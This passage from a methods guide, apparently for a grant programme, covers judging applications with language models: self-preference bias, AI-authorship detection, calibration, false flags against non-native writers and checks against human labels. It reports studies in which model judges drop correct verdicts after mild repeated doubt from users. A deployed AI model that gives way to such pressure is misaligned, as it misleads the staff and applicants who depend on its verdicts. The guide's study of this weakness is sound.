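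Subtracting ρ<sub>other</sub> seems unlikely to also remove a general preference for a certain style, though Yang and colleagues argue that it does. Suppose a model rates answers with bullet points higher and uses bullet points in its own answers. This preference helps its own answer against any answer in plain prose. In pairs of answers by other models, the preference helps the target about as often as it hurts the target, so the subtraction doesn't cancel it. The measure therefore combines a preference for the model's own text with a preference for text in a similar style.

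The definition of equal quality is also imperfect. The two scoring models' ratings had a rank correlation of only 0.66. On deliberately difficult cases, human experts agreed with the method 79.8% of the time about whether two answers were equally good.

For the grant programme, the cause of the bias matters less than its effect, because applicants who draft with the same model that scores them could gain or lose points whatever the cause. Yang and colleagues had strongly biased models choose the better of two answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, with the majority deciding. This reduced the bias by 31.5% on average compared with scoring each answer alone, so part of the improvement may come from comparing answers in pairs. Using judges from several companies would dilute a preference for any one model's writing.

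## AI-likelihood scores

An AI-likelihood score of 70 can stand for the chance that a model wrote the application, the share of it that a model wrote, or how closely its style resembles AI writing. These can be far apart for the same text. In this invented example, each application would get a 70 under one of the meanings:

| What staff know about the application | Chance that AI wrote any of it | AI-written share | Resemblance to AI style |
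|---|---|---|---|
| Only the text, which has mixed signs | 70 | Unknown | 50 |
| Drafts show that a model wrote 700 of its 1,000 words | 100 | 70 | 30 |
| The archive holds the same text from 2015 | 0 | 0 | 70 |

A text's drafting history can show that a claim about the share written by AI is wrong, and a comparison with known AI texts can do the same for a claim about its style. Showing that a stated chance of AI authorship is wrong requires a collection of texts of known origin.

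The grant programme's schema has a field for the probability that a model wrote the text. The best recent results, reported by Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) in *Frontier models need only one text*, come from asking models to estimate AI's share of a text from 0 to 1 and counting the text as AI if the answer is at least 0.5. With that prompt, an answer of 0.7 means the model estimates that AI wrote 70% of the text, not that there is a 70% chance AI wrote it.

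### Edited and co-written texts

The probability that a model wrote a text is well defined only if a person or a model wrote all of it. Many applicants write a draft and have a model correct the English, or ask a model for ideas and write them up themselves. Desai and colleagues therefore judge a text's ideas, meaning what the author decided to express, separately from its prose. Either can come from a person or a model, which gives four cases.

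Researchers disagree about when edited text counts as AI-written. In the collections that Desai and colleagues used, any human text that has passed through a model counts, although the lightest edits in one collection changed a median of only 2% of the words. Pangram, a commercial detector, labels a text as AI-assisted only when the editing exceeds a threshold. The same document can get different labels under the two definitions, so Desai and colleagues did not score Pangram on these texts.

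Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, had a model lightly edit published abstracts and measured how often two commercial detectors flagged them:

| Abstracts | Pangram | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| 2013–2015, original | 0% | 0% |
| 2013–2015, lightly edited by AI | 64% | 38% |
| 2023–2025, original | 14.9% | 8.9% |
| 2023–2025, lightly edited by AI | 80% | 49% |

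Some of the recent originals may already contain AI writing, so only the older ones give a clean false positive rate. Karr and colleagues treat flags on the edited abstracts as a risk of false accusation, because people wrote the abstracts and the editing stayed within common guidelines. Desai and colleagues would count the same flags as correct. Their test has a group of texts with human ideas and AI prose, and the correct label for these is AI prose. Claude Fable 5.2 gave that label to 81% of them, although the group also includes texts that a model wrote in full from a person's ideas.

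The programme has to decide which uses of AI it objects to before it can tell a correct flag from a false one. If it allows language editing but wants the applicants' own ideas, it should ask the model whether the ideas came from AI. Models differ widely in how often they detect this. When people wrote stories in their own words from a model's ideas, Fable 5.2 identified the ideas as AI-generated in 98% of cases and Gemini 4 Argon in 30%. The rates for research plans may be higher or lower.

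### How a general model judges authorship

When the grant programme asks a general model for an AI likelihood, the model has only the text and what it learned in training about how people and models write. It has no log of what it or other models have written for other users. A trained detector has no such log either, but its developers have adjusted it on many texts of known origin so that its output separates human writing from AI writing.

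In *READER*, Su, Ye and colleagues (2026) built a detector of this kind, also called READER, from a small open model. They trained it on 19,684 texts with an explanation and a correct label, and on another 77,103 with only the label. It gives its reasons before its verdict, which makes it easy to compare with a general model. One human-written test item was a five-sentence story about a man named Dallas on holiday in Florida. GPT-5.2 took the simple, generic sentences as a sign of AI, while READER correctly took their simplicity as a sign of casual human writing.

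The same stylistic feature can thus support either verdict, and a fluent explanation is weak evidence that the verdict is correct. Another item was an AI-written cat food review that mentioned a cat with fish and beef allergies. All five general models in the test attributed it to a person, and four cited the allergies as the kind of detail that comes from experience. All five were wrong on 104 of the 1,200 texts.

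Newer models recognise style much better, but they still appear to infer authorship from it. When Desai and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5.5 which company's model had written a text, it was right for 98% of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. But it never named the exact model for texts from 24 models released in 2026. It also attributed nearly all texts by Kimi K3, a Chinese model, to Claude, perhaps because Kimi's developer had trained it on Claude's output.

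Dates in a text can also mislead a judge. Opus 5.5's explanations sometimes cited a date from before language models were common as proof that a text was human. When it used this argument on texts with human ideas and AI prose, it classified the prose correctly 35.4% of the time, compared with 80.3% for all such texts. But changing every year to 2026 in 190 dated documents altered at most four verdicts, so the dates seldom decided the outcome.

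### Prompted models, trained detectors and experienced readers

Until recently, prompted models were poor detectors. In the test by Su and colleagues, published in May 2026, READER classified 95.3% of texts correctly. Gemini 3 Pro reached 73.1%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 71.1%, GPT-5.2 66.4% and Qwen3-Max 53.0%. Guessing would have given 50%. Accuracy also depended on the prompt. GPT-5, which wrote the training explanations, was right 72% of the time with the best of five prompts and 62% with one that asked only for a verdict.

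By November 2026 the best general models had caught up. Desai and colleagues ran 72 models on the same 860 documents. Accuracy on prose rose from 55% for GPT-4o, released in 2024, to 75% for GPT-5.2 and 94% for Claude Fable 5.2. The table shows how often some of the current systems were right about who wrote the prose:

| System | Fully human texts | Fully AI texts | Human ideas, AI prose |
|---|---|---|---|
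| Claude Fable 5.2 | 100% | 96.5% | 81.2% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 99.6% | 98.6% | 79.6% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.6% | 96.5% | 78.6% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (open) | 98.7% | 95.1% | 61.9% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (open) | 85.6% | 89.5% | 53.4% |
| Pangram 4.1 (trained detector) | 100% | 96.5% | – |

On a larger set of 9,687 human texts in English, Pangram 4.1 flagged none and Gemini 4 Carbon flagged one. DeepSeek's figure in the table implies that it wrongly flagged about one human text in seven, so the best models' results are a poor guide to a cheaper model's accuracy.

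False positive rates were higher on newer texts. On news articles published after all the models were released, the general models flagged between 0.5% and 5% of the articles Pangram had labelled human. Some of these flags may be correct, since Pangram's labels served as the reference and the true authorship is unknown. One of the researchers works for Pangram Labs. If 2,700 of the grant programme's 3,000 applications were human-written, a false positive rate of 0.01% would probably produce no false flags in a round, while a rate of 5% would produce 135.

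The prompt in this study also required the models to list their observations with quotations, weigh them and name the deciding factor before giving the shares. Asking for explanations raised GPT-6.1 Sol's accuracy on ideas by more than 10 percentage points for texts with human ideas and AI prose. A function with a single ai_likelihood field may therefore do worse than the results in the table.

Trained detectors vary at least as much as general models. *Show, Don't TELL* (Creo and Ranganath, 2026) compared 16 detectors on 5,000 texts, leaving out commercial services and prompted general models. It used AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen AI text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen human one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The paper's own detector, TELL, reached 0.927, and an older one, MAGE, reached 0.913. However, with cut-offs that flagged 1% of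 human texts, TELL caught 63.8% of the AI texts and MAGE only 4.2%. Detectors with nearly the same AUROC can therefore perform very differently when false accusations must be rare, because only the texts with the highest scores are then flagged.

Results also change with the test collection. Creo and Ranganath list four published AUROC figures for the detector Fast-DetectGPT, ranging from 0.99 in its developers' article to 0.46, which is worse than guessing. Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026), in *Detecting the Machine*, found that detectors they had trained were nearly perfect on texts like their training data but did worse on other kinds. Small tests can make a detector look better than it is. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports that Pangram and GPTZero made no mistakes on 200 human and 200 AI texts, but a detector with a true false positive rate of 1.5% would still have about a 5% chance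 of classifying 200 human texts correctly.

Most people are poor at recognising AI text. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites six experiments in which 4,600 participants judged self-introductions correctly about 50% to 52% of the time. Frequent users of language models can do much better. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025), people labelled non-fiction articles as human or AI. The majority vote of five frequent users was wrong on only one of 300 articles, while people who rarely used the models did badly and were overconfident. The programme's reviewers may belong to either group, and the programme can find out by testing them on texts of known origin.

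### How firmly judges hold their verdicts

*Jagged Judges*, a Meta study published in August 2026, measured how easily models change their verdicts. Nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI judged safety, toxicity, political responses and whether AI had written a text. They gave either a binary verdict or a score from 1 to 5. A score generally had to move by at least two points to count as a change.

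Trivial changes to the request had little effect. Averaged over all the tasks, verdicts changed between 2% and 9% of the time, depending on the model. The researchers then expressed mild doubt about the verdict, repeatedly, over up to ten turns of conversation. AI detection was the least stable task in this test:

| Test on AI detection, average of nine models | Two-way verdict | Score from 1 to 5 |
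|---|---|---|
| Same request repeated ten times | 6.7% | 3.3% |
| Random string added to the prompt | 10.7% | 6.3% |
| Mild doubt, repeated | 41.2% | 44.7% |

The next highest rates under mild doubt were 33.4% for a two-way verdict on safety and 27.3% for a score on whether a political response was a refusal. A single expression of doubt had much less effect, changing an average of 14.0% of two-way verdicts and 0.5% of scores across all the datasets.

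The study chose items on which judges were likely to be uncertain, which raises the rates of changed verdicts. On one safety task, mild doubt changed 28.0% of verdicts on the chosen items and 19.6% on an ordinary sample. For AI detection, the researchers saw no way to predict which texts would be difficult, so they only balanced human and AI texts among the 100 they used. The instability of those verdicts is therefore less easily explained by the selection. However, the nine models are older than the best detectors in the study by Desai and colleagues, and most had their reasoning turned off.

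People don't normally challenge a model that scores applications through a function call, but the result matters if an applicant appeals and staff ask the same model to reconsider. On the tasks with known answers, more than half of the changes under pushback were from right to wrong, so a changed verdict is no evidence that the appeal is justified. Disagreement among the nine models' first verdicts was a better warning sign, because the more evenly the models split on a text, the more likely their verdicts were to change later. Staff could therefore treat disagreement between several models as a reason to disregard the score.

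### Calibration

A judge's probabilities are calibrated if, for every value *p*,

$$P(\text{AI-written}\mid\text{score}=p)=p$$

To test this, the programme could collect 1,000 applications of known origin and group them by score (the figures are invented):

| Stated probability | Applications | Actually AI-written | True share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 400 | 20 | 5% |
| 50% | 200 | 60 | 30% |
| 90% | 400 | 280 | 70% |

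The judge overstates the probability in every group. The average gap, weighted by the number of applications, is 0.4 × 5 + 0.2 × 20 + 0.4 × 20, or 14 percentage points. Researchers call this average the expected calibration error. A low error does not make a judge useful. In this collection 36% of the applications are AI-written, so a judge that gave every application 36% would have an error of zero, but its scores would not distinguish AI-written applications from the others.

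Calibration also depends on how common AI writing is. In the earlier odds calculation, a score of 0.8 that was right when half the texts were AI-written corresponded to a probability of only about 0.31 when a tenth were. The judge is still four times as likely to give this score to an AI text as to a human one, but there are now nine human texts for every AI text, so only 4 of every 13 texts with the score are AI-written.

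If π is the share of AI texts in the collection on which the scores were calibrated and π′ the share in the new one, the corrected probability is

$$p'=\frac{p\,\pi'/\pi}{p\,\pi'/\pi+(1-p)(1-\pi')/(1-\pi)}$$

The correction can go in either direction. For scores calibrated on an even mixture, it gives:

| Score | 10% AI-written | 30% AI-written | 80% AI-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
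| 0.80 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.94 |
| 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The formula assumes that only the mixture has changed. If applicants switch to a new model whose style the judge does not recognise, or start to edit AI drafts by hand, the AI texts will get different scores, and the programme has to calibrate again on new texts. Using the formula also requires an estimate of π′, which cannot be obtained from a single application.

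None of the detection studies above tested whether a prompted model's stated probability of AI authorship is calibrated. The closest evidence comes from a harder task, in which Desai and colleagues asked models to name the person who wrote a text and state their confidence. On public texts, Claude Fable 5.2 was on average 17% confident and right 27% of the time, so it was underconfident. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had the highest average confidence of the five models and did very poorly. *Jagged Judges* cites work from 2024 in which models were badly overconfident, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was overconfident about its own answers in Dai and Wang's experiment. Because models can be either underconfident or overconfident, a correction for one model may make another model's scores worse.

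Scores from trained detectors are not comparable either. *Who Writes What* (2025) reports how many human texts older detectors would flag at a cut-off of 0.95. The rate was 0% for Binoculars, 10.4% for a detector trained on ChatGPT's answers and 75.3% for LLMDet. A score of 0.95 from LLMDet therefore does not mean a 5% risk of error.

### People wrongly accused of using AI

The best-known evidence of unfair accusations comes from a 2023 study by Liang and colleagues, which tested seven detectors on essays for TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers. The detectors classified more than half of these essays as AI-generated but were almost always right about essays by American eighth-graders, according to *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025). *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) reports that the worst detector flagged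 nearly 98% of the TOEFL essays.

The essays that all seven detectors flagged had low perplexity, meaning a language model could easily predict their wording. When ChatGPT made the vocabulary of the human-written TOEFL essays sound more native, the detectors flagged far fewer of them, and when it simplified the American essays, they flagged more. The detectors therefore penalised a limited vocabulary.

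Later results are better, but they leave some doubt about how detectors treat certain writers. Turnitin, which sells a detector to universities, responded that its false positive rate was significantly higher for non-native writers only on texts under 300 words, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026). *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested GPTZero and Pangram on essays that applicants had submitted before ChatGPT's release. Both had very low false positive rates when only the label "AI" counted as a positive. Pangram's rate was much higher when "mixed" labels also counted. GPTZero's rate rose about tenfold when "mixed" labels and less confident verdicts were both included. The risk to an honest applicant therefore depends partly on how an institution treats "mixed" labels.

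Gemini 4 Carbon falsely flagged only one of 9,687 human texts, which is also reassuring because no group of writers in that collection can have had more than one false flag. But Desai and colleagues left out texts in other languages and texts that might have involved machine translation, which some honest applicants use. *Style as a Confound* (2026) points out that subject and academic conventions can also raise a non-native writer's score, and proposes comparing each text with a language-edited version by the same author to isolate the effect of language. A prompted judge could repeat the old error for a different reason. GPT-5.2 called the story about Dallas AI-generated because of its simple, repetitive sentences, which language learners also often write.

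Evidence that people and detectors mistake autistic writers' style for AI is still anecdotal, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated*. Detectors also miss AI text. When Karr and colleagues ran AI-written abstracts through software that disguises AI text, the detectors flagged fewer than 4% of them. Because 38% to 80% of lightly edited human abstracts were flagged, an author who follows the rules could face a greater risk of accusation than one who sets out to deceive.

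A score also gives an accused writer little to respond to. Creo and Ranganath describe a professor who accuses a student because a detector returned "95% AI" and then cannot defend the accusation at a hearing. TELL marks the passages behind its verdict so that a reader can judge them. When the researchers inspected some of its mistakes, they often found no recognisable sign of human or AI writing. In such cases, the accused can dispute the explanation but cannot use it to prove who wrote the text. Drafts and version histories are better evidence of authorship.

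Suspicion can also depend on who the writer appears to be. In *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms*, Kadoma, Metaxa and Naaman (2024) showed participants press releases attributed to invented freelancers with names and photographs. Separate experiments varied the freelancers' gender, race and apparent nationality. Participants suspected men of using AI somewhat more than women, and freelancers with East Asian names and faces somewhat more than white freelancers with names common in America. The researchers report no comparable difference between Black and white freelancers.

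Participants who suspected AI use also rated the writing lower and were less willing to hire the freelancer. This was true for all groups, with no sign that suspicion hurt one group more than another. The participants formed their own suspicions, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of suspicion on the ratings from the effect of weak writing on suspicion. The grant programme can still guard against both problems with little effort by hiding names from the judge here too, and by keeping the AI-likelihood score from reviewers until they have rated the application's quality.

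## Checking scores against human judgement and correcting for error

The grant programme can't assume its judge is as accurate as the judges in other studies, because its applications, wording and possibly its model are different. The programme has to test each score for the decision it will inform.

Researchers often skip this step, though less often than the 8% figure cited by Vaugrante and Hagendorff suggests. The figure comes from *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026), which examined 3,334 conference papers on text generation from 2020 to 2025. Of the 679 papers that used a judge, 254 (37%) explicitly compared it with human judgement. Those 254 are fewer than 8% of all the papers examined, including those that didn't use a judge. Another 179 papers collected both kinds of rating without comparing them, although in about three-quarters of these, people and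 the judge rated at least one of the same criteria.

Where researchers compared scores with human judgement, the median correlation was moderately high for overall quality but around 0.4 or lower for fluency and coherence. Good agreement on one field is therefore weak evidence of good agreement on the others.

### Designing the check

Suppose the programme wants to skip the full review of applications that score below 30 for relevance. Before looking at any results, staff should write down what counts as relevant and what error rate they would accept, for example at most 2% of skipped applications being relevant. If they then read a random sample of 150 low-scoring applications and find none relevant, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 2% of all the low-scoring applications are relevant. This calculation would not work for applications chosen because somebody found them interesting.

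Several people should label each application independently, without seeing the judge's score or reasons. *Self-reflection in Automated Qualitative Coding* (2026) describes an audit in which a researcher read the model's reasons while checking passages it had flagged. The researcher was supposed to judge each passage only against the definition, but the paper acknowledges a remaining risk of bias towards the model's view. For several categories, the model also flagged more passages than expected from the human-labelled test set, so the programme should take another sample once the judge has scored the whole round.

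The final test must use only applications that staff did not use to improve the prompt. Suppose staff try 20 prompts on 50 applications, and every prompt would agree with them 70% of the time in the long run. If the prompts' errors are independent, the best one will appear to agree with staff about 82% of the time by chance. On new applications, its agreement would fall to about 70%. Fang and colleagues also stress avoiding this kind of overfitting when improving prompts.

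Overall agreement can be high even when the judge does poorly on a small group. If a tenth of applicants write in a second language, and the judge agrees with staff on 60% of their applications and 90% of the rest, overall agreement is still 87%. A random sample of 150 would contain only about 15 applications from the smaller group. Staff can draw extra applications from that group, as long as they record how likely each application was to enter the sample and weight the overall result accordingly.

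### The alternative annotator test

People also disagree with one another, so there is no obvious level of agreement that a judge should reach. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) therefore compares the judge with individual people. The test needs at least three people to label the same items, and 50 to 100 items are usually enough.

The test leaves out one person at a time. For each item, it measures how close the judge's score is to the scores of the remaining people, and how close the omitted person's score is to them. It then calculates two shares. One is the share of items on which the judge is at least as close as the omitted person, and the other is the share on which the person is at least as close as the judge. Ties count towards both. The judge wins against person *j* if the data show, beyond chance, that

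$$\rho^{\text{judge}}_j>\rho^{\text{person}}_j-\varepsilon$$

where each ρ is one of these shares and ε is an allowance for the judge's lower cost. Calderon and colleagues recommend an allowance of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators such as trained students, and 0.1 for crowd workers. The more expensive the people, the more accuracy a researcher may be willing to give up to save their time.

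Here is the test for three expert reviewers and 100 applications, with an allowance of 0.2 (the figures are invented):

| Reviewer left out | Judge closer | Reviewer closer | Equally close | Judge's share | Reviewer's share | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33 | 30 | 37 | 70% | 67% | 0.002 |
| B | 28 | 34 | 38 | 66% | 72% | 0.040 |
| C | 31 | 30 | 39 | 70% | 69% | 0.004 |

The p-value is the probability of a result at least this favourable if the judge only just missed the required standard. Three comparisons give the judge three chances to win by luck, so the test applies a stricter threshold than the usual 0.05. The judge wins against two of the three reviewers, A and C, and passes because the test requires wins against at least half. With an allowance of 0.1 it would win against none, so anyone who reports a pass should also report and justify the allowance.

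Calderon and colleagues tried six models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on ten datasets. With some form of prompt, at least one model passed on every dataset except MT-Bench. On SummEval, a collection of rated news summaries, no model passed until the prompt included four scored examples. Results also varied within datasets. On photographs of skin lesions, every model tested passed on colour-related features but struggled with shape.

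A model can also pass without distinguishing between items. Human raters gave 89% of the news summaries the top score for consistency. Mistral-7B's scores were similarly skewed, and it passed on consistency, although its scores across all four attributes had a correlation of only 0.12 with human ratings. A suspicion judge that gave every application 0 could pass in the same way if fraud is rare. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving rare labels more weight.

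Even without this problem, a judge can pass while doing worse than the omitted person. With enough items and an allowance of 0.2, it can still pass if the person is closer on 35% of items and the judge on only 20%. The test also compares the judge with one reviewer at a time. An average of three reviewers is usually more reliable than any one of them, so a pass is better evidence for replacing one member of a panel than for replacing the whole panel.

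The original test requires the same people to label every item, which is impractical if each reviewer reads only some of the applications. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws random items with three human labels each, replaces one of the three with the model's label, and measures how much the panel's agreement changes. By default, disagreement may grow by at most a tenth. On the news summaries, the human raters' Krippendorff's alpha was 0.60, so their disagreement was 0.40 and alpha could fall to 0.56. Replacing one person with Gemini 3.1 Pro raised alpha to 0.65.

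Omar and colleagues tested 18 models, many of them recent, on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, models passed in 35% of 201 combinations of model and dataset. The figure was 47% when each model could use its best prompt, though this gives a model several attempts to pass. Results varied widely by dataset. All the models passed on restaurant reviews, but none passed on persuasion, where replacing one person with a model reduced alpha from 0.31 to 0.18 or less.

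One image dataset had known correct answers, so Omar and colleagues could check the test itself. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. In simulations, however, a model that answered at random could pass when alpha among people was below 0.1. They recommend using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2, and say that about 100 items are often enough.

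### When people legitimately disagree

Both tests rely on a standard that people share. If two-thirds of the reviewers value originality and the rest value feasibility, a judge that follows the majority can pass while disregarding the minority. Omar and colleagues suggest running the test separately for each group, which requires at least three labels per item from each group.

Disagreement can also come from the way the question is put. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, study rating tasks in which more than one answer can be reasonable. Most studies make raters choose a single answer, which hides whether they thought another was equally defensible. In this invented example, ten staff members decide whether two applications are suspicious:

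| | Application A | Application B |
|---|---|---|
| Only "no" is reasonable | 6 | 0 |
| Only "yes" is reasonable | 4 | 0 |
| Both are reasonable | 0 | 10 |
| Choose "yes" when they must pick one | 4 | 4 |
| Consider "yes" reasonable | 4 | 10 |

With a forced choice, the applications look identical, and the majority label for both is "no". But if the programme's policy is to check a partner whenever at least half the staff think suspicion is reasonable, it should check B and not A. Scoring against the majority label would mark a judge wrong for answering "yes" for B, although every staff member considers that answer defensible.

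This can lead researchers to choose the wrong judge. Guerdan and colleagues compared five commercial models that rated the toxicity of online comments. The model they chose with the usual validation method performed 34% worse than the one they chose after allowing for multiple reasonable answers. This is one experiment on one attribute, so the loss could be smaller or larger for grant applications.

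The programme can avoid the problem by asking staff to mark every answer they consider reasonable, or by adding a "maybe" option for cases where both "yes" and "no" are reasonable. It should then compare the judge's answers with the whole distribution of staff answers. Guerdan and colleagues separate real differences in interpretation from lapses in attention. Asking staff to label some applications again could help to reveal those lapses. The programme must also set a policy on how many people have to consider an application suspicious before it acts, because no measure of agreement can determine that number.

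### How errors affect later conclusions

A judge can agree with people on almost every item and still lead to a false conclusion. Suppose the programme compares 1,500 applicants who write in their first language with 1,500 who write in a second. In each group, 2% have invented a partner. The judge flags every fraud but also wrongly flags 2% of the honest first-language applicants and 8% of the honest second-language applicants (the figures are invented):

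| | First language | Second language |
|---|---|---|
| True rate of fraud | 2% | 2% |
| Flagged by the judge | 4% | 10% |

The judge classifies 95% of applications correctly, yet its flags make second-language applicants look two and a half times as likely to commit fraud. A larger sample would only make this false difference look more certain. Camuffo and colleagues cite work by Ludwig and colleagues showing that errors related to the variables under study can bias an analysis however small the average error is.

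In *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), Baumann, Röttger and colleagues measured how often model labels lead to wrong conclusions. They collected 37 labelling tasks from published social science, such as deciding whether a sentence from a party manifesto is economically left-wing or right-wing. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between two groups of texts, once with human labels and once with labels from each of 18 models. They counted a conclusion as wrong if the model's labels gave a different result from the human labels.

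The overall error rate, which gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference, ranged from 31% for the best models to 50% for the smallest. When the human labels showed no significant difference, the models' labels still showed a significant difference in 26% to 33% of cases, depending on the model. With GPT-4o's labels, 32% of the real differences disappeared and another 4% changed direction.

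Some of these errors arise because statistical significance has a strict cut-off. A few changed labels can push a result near the threshold across it, and error rates for such results approached 70%. But errors were also common for results far from the threshold. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better, though in the study large models did only slightly better than medium-sized ones.

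High accuracy on individual texts did not reliably prevent wrong conclusions. On one task, some labels had an F1 score of 0.93 and still led to wrong conclusions half the time. Passing the alternative annotator test did not guarantee correct conclusions either, and agreement among the human annotators did not predict the error rate.

Researchers can also exploit this instability. For 94% of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one tested combination of model and prompt produced a significant result. Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers register their choice of model and prompt in advance and report every combination they try.

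### Correcting a total with a labelled sample

If people label a random sample, the programme can correct an average even when the judge is biased. This idea underlies two statistical methods from 2023, prediction-powered inference and design-based supervised learning. In its simplest form, the corrected average is

$$\hat{\theta}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}f_i+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\in S}(h_i-f_i)$$

where *f<sub>i</sub>* is the judge's label for item *i*, *h<sub>i</sub>* is the human label, *N* is the number of all items and *S* is the random sample of *n* items that people have labelled. The first term is the judge's average on everything. The second is the average gap between people and the judge on the sample.

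Suppose the judge flags 14% of 3,000 applications as off-topic. (These and the following figures are invented.) Staff label a random 300. The judge flags 13% of these and staff flag 8%, so the gap is −5 percentage points and the corrected estimate is 14% minus 5 points, or 9%. Staff labels alone would have given 8%. The corrected estimate is a point higher because, by chance, the judge flagged a slightly smaller share of the sample than of the whole round.

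The judge's scores help more when its errors are consistent. In the sample, the judge calls 39 applications off-topic and staff call 24 off-topic. If the judge's 39 include all 24, the corrected estimate has a typical error of about 1.2 points, compared with 1.5 for the staff labels alone. But if the judge misses 4 of the 24 and wrongly includes 19 others, the average gap between judge and staff is the same but the typical error is about 1.5 points, so the judge's 3,000 labels add nothing to the 300 from staff.

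The sample does not have to give every application the same chance, as long as staff know each one's chance and none is zero. They can then calculate a corrected value for each application:

$$\tilde{y}_i=f_i+\frac{R_i}{\pi_i}(h_i-f_i)$$

Here *R<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if a person labelled the application and 0 otherwise, and π<sub>i</sub> is its probability of being in the sample. The average of these values is the corrected total. Sampling more heavily where the judge is likely to be wrong might make sense, because dividing by π<sub>i</sub> compensates for the uneven sampling.

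The method corrects totals but not individual scores. If the judge marks an application as off-topic (1), staff disagree (0) and the chance of selection was one in ten, its corrected value is 1 + 10 × (0 − 1), or −9. That number is useful in an average but meaningless for the application itself. Staff would know that the judge's count of 420 off-topic applications is about 150 too high, but not which applications were wrongly marked. Correcting individual scores with anchor items is a separate task, and it still leaves errors on particular applications.

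Comparing groups requires a separate correction for each group, estimated from its own labelled sample. Applying an overall gap of −5 points to every score would not remove the false difference between first-language and second-language applicants, because the judge's errors differ between the groups. The method also treats human labels as correct, so any distortion from forced choices carries over into the corrected total, as Guerdan and colleagues warn.

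Baumann and colleagues tested design-based supervised learning and a related method that chooses which texts people should label. Both greatly reduced false findings, and the second brought them down to the intended 5% with as few as 100 human labels. But the methods missed more real differences than simply mixing human and model labels did, by up to 60 percentage points. Part of that loss is unavoidable, because an analysis that reports too many differences will also report more real ones by chance.

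Using only the human labels often worked as well or better. With 100 human labels and no model labels, false findings occurred about 10% of the time, compared with 30% to 40% for uncorrected mixtures of human and model labels. With 1,000 human labels, the overall error rate was about 20%, the lowest of any approach on average. So if the programme only wants to know what share of applications is off-topic, it should first check whether a human-labelled sample alone gives a precise enough answer.

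### Tests without reference labels

When there are no trustworthy labels, for example because experts can't agree on quality, the programme can still check whether the scores behave as expected.

One option is to compare groups known to differ. Staff could ask 50 applicants for an early draft and score it alongside the final version. If the final versions don't score higher on average, something is probably wrong with the judge. If they do, that is weaker evidence that the judge works, because final versions may also be longer or more polished. The rise in No More Marking's scores with children's age has the same limitation.

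Deliberate edits help show what affects a score. For 100 applications, staff could make one version without the timetable and another without an equally long passage that only repeats earlier points. Only the first edit should lower the quality score. Suppose the score falls for 80 applications after the first edit and for 70 after the second (invented figures). The judge is then reacting mostly to the loss of text, but testing only the first edit would have made it look sensitive to planning. A judge that responds correctly to both edits could still score every application 20 points too high, so edits can't validate a cut-off.

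A third option is to compare the judge with a different method, as in the multitrait-multimethod matrix. This works best when the two methods are unlikely to fail for the same reasons. A company register can be out of date, but awkward English in the application won't affect it. If suspicion scores are higher for partners missing from the register, that is better evidence that the scores are valid than agreement with a second language model, which could be misled by the same awkward English.

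### Why agreement among models is weak evidence

Suppose three judges each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time. In the first case, their errors are independent. In the second, all three are wrong on the same 10% of items, and their remaining errors are independent (the figures are invented):

| | Independent errors | Partly shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Each judge is right | 80% | 80% |
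| All three agree | 52% | 73% |
| Right when all three agree | 98% | 86% |

When judges share errors, they agree more often, but the answers they agree on are less likely to be right. A high rate of agreement therefore can't show that the judges are accurate unless there is other reason to think their errors are independent.

There is evidence that the errors of model judges are often not independent. When Vaugrante and Hagendorff had models rate toxicity, alpha among the models was 0.96, while their agreement with people was between 0.91 and 0.94, depending on the prompt. Noise in the human ratings is too small to explain the difference. Fifteen people rated each sentence, and an alpha of 0.68 between individuals implies a reliability of about 0.97 for their average. The models must therefore have departed from the human ratings in similar ways, probably in part because of the scale from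 −3 to 3.

A majority vote can't remove such errors. In their survey of papers, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues asked three models whether each paper used automatic measures to evaluate generated text. On 110 papers that researchers also labelled, the models were right 74%, 75% and 70% of the time, and their majority vote was right 72% of the time. A fourth model then revised the labels. The final labels were right 75% of the time, and nearly all the errors were wrong "yes" answers. The researchers judged that many of the papers wrongly labelled "yes" were not about text generation, so the models had made the same mistake about what belonged in the survey.

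Disagreement is more informative, because at least one of the judges must be wrong if the question has a single right answer. The grant programme's staff could start by reading the applications its judges disagree on. They should also label a random sample of those the judges agree on, since errors that all the judges share can only be found there.
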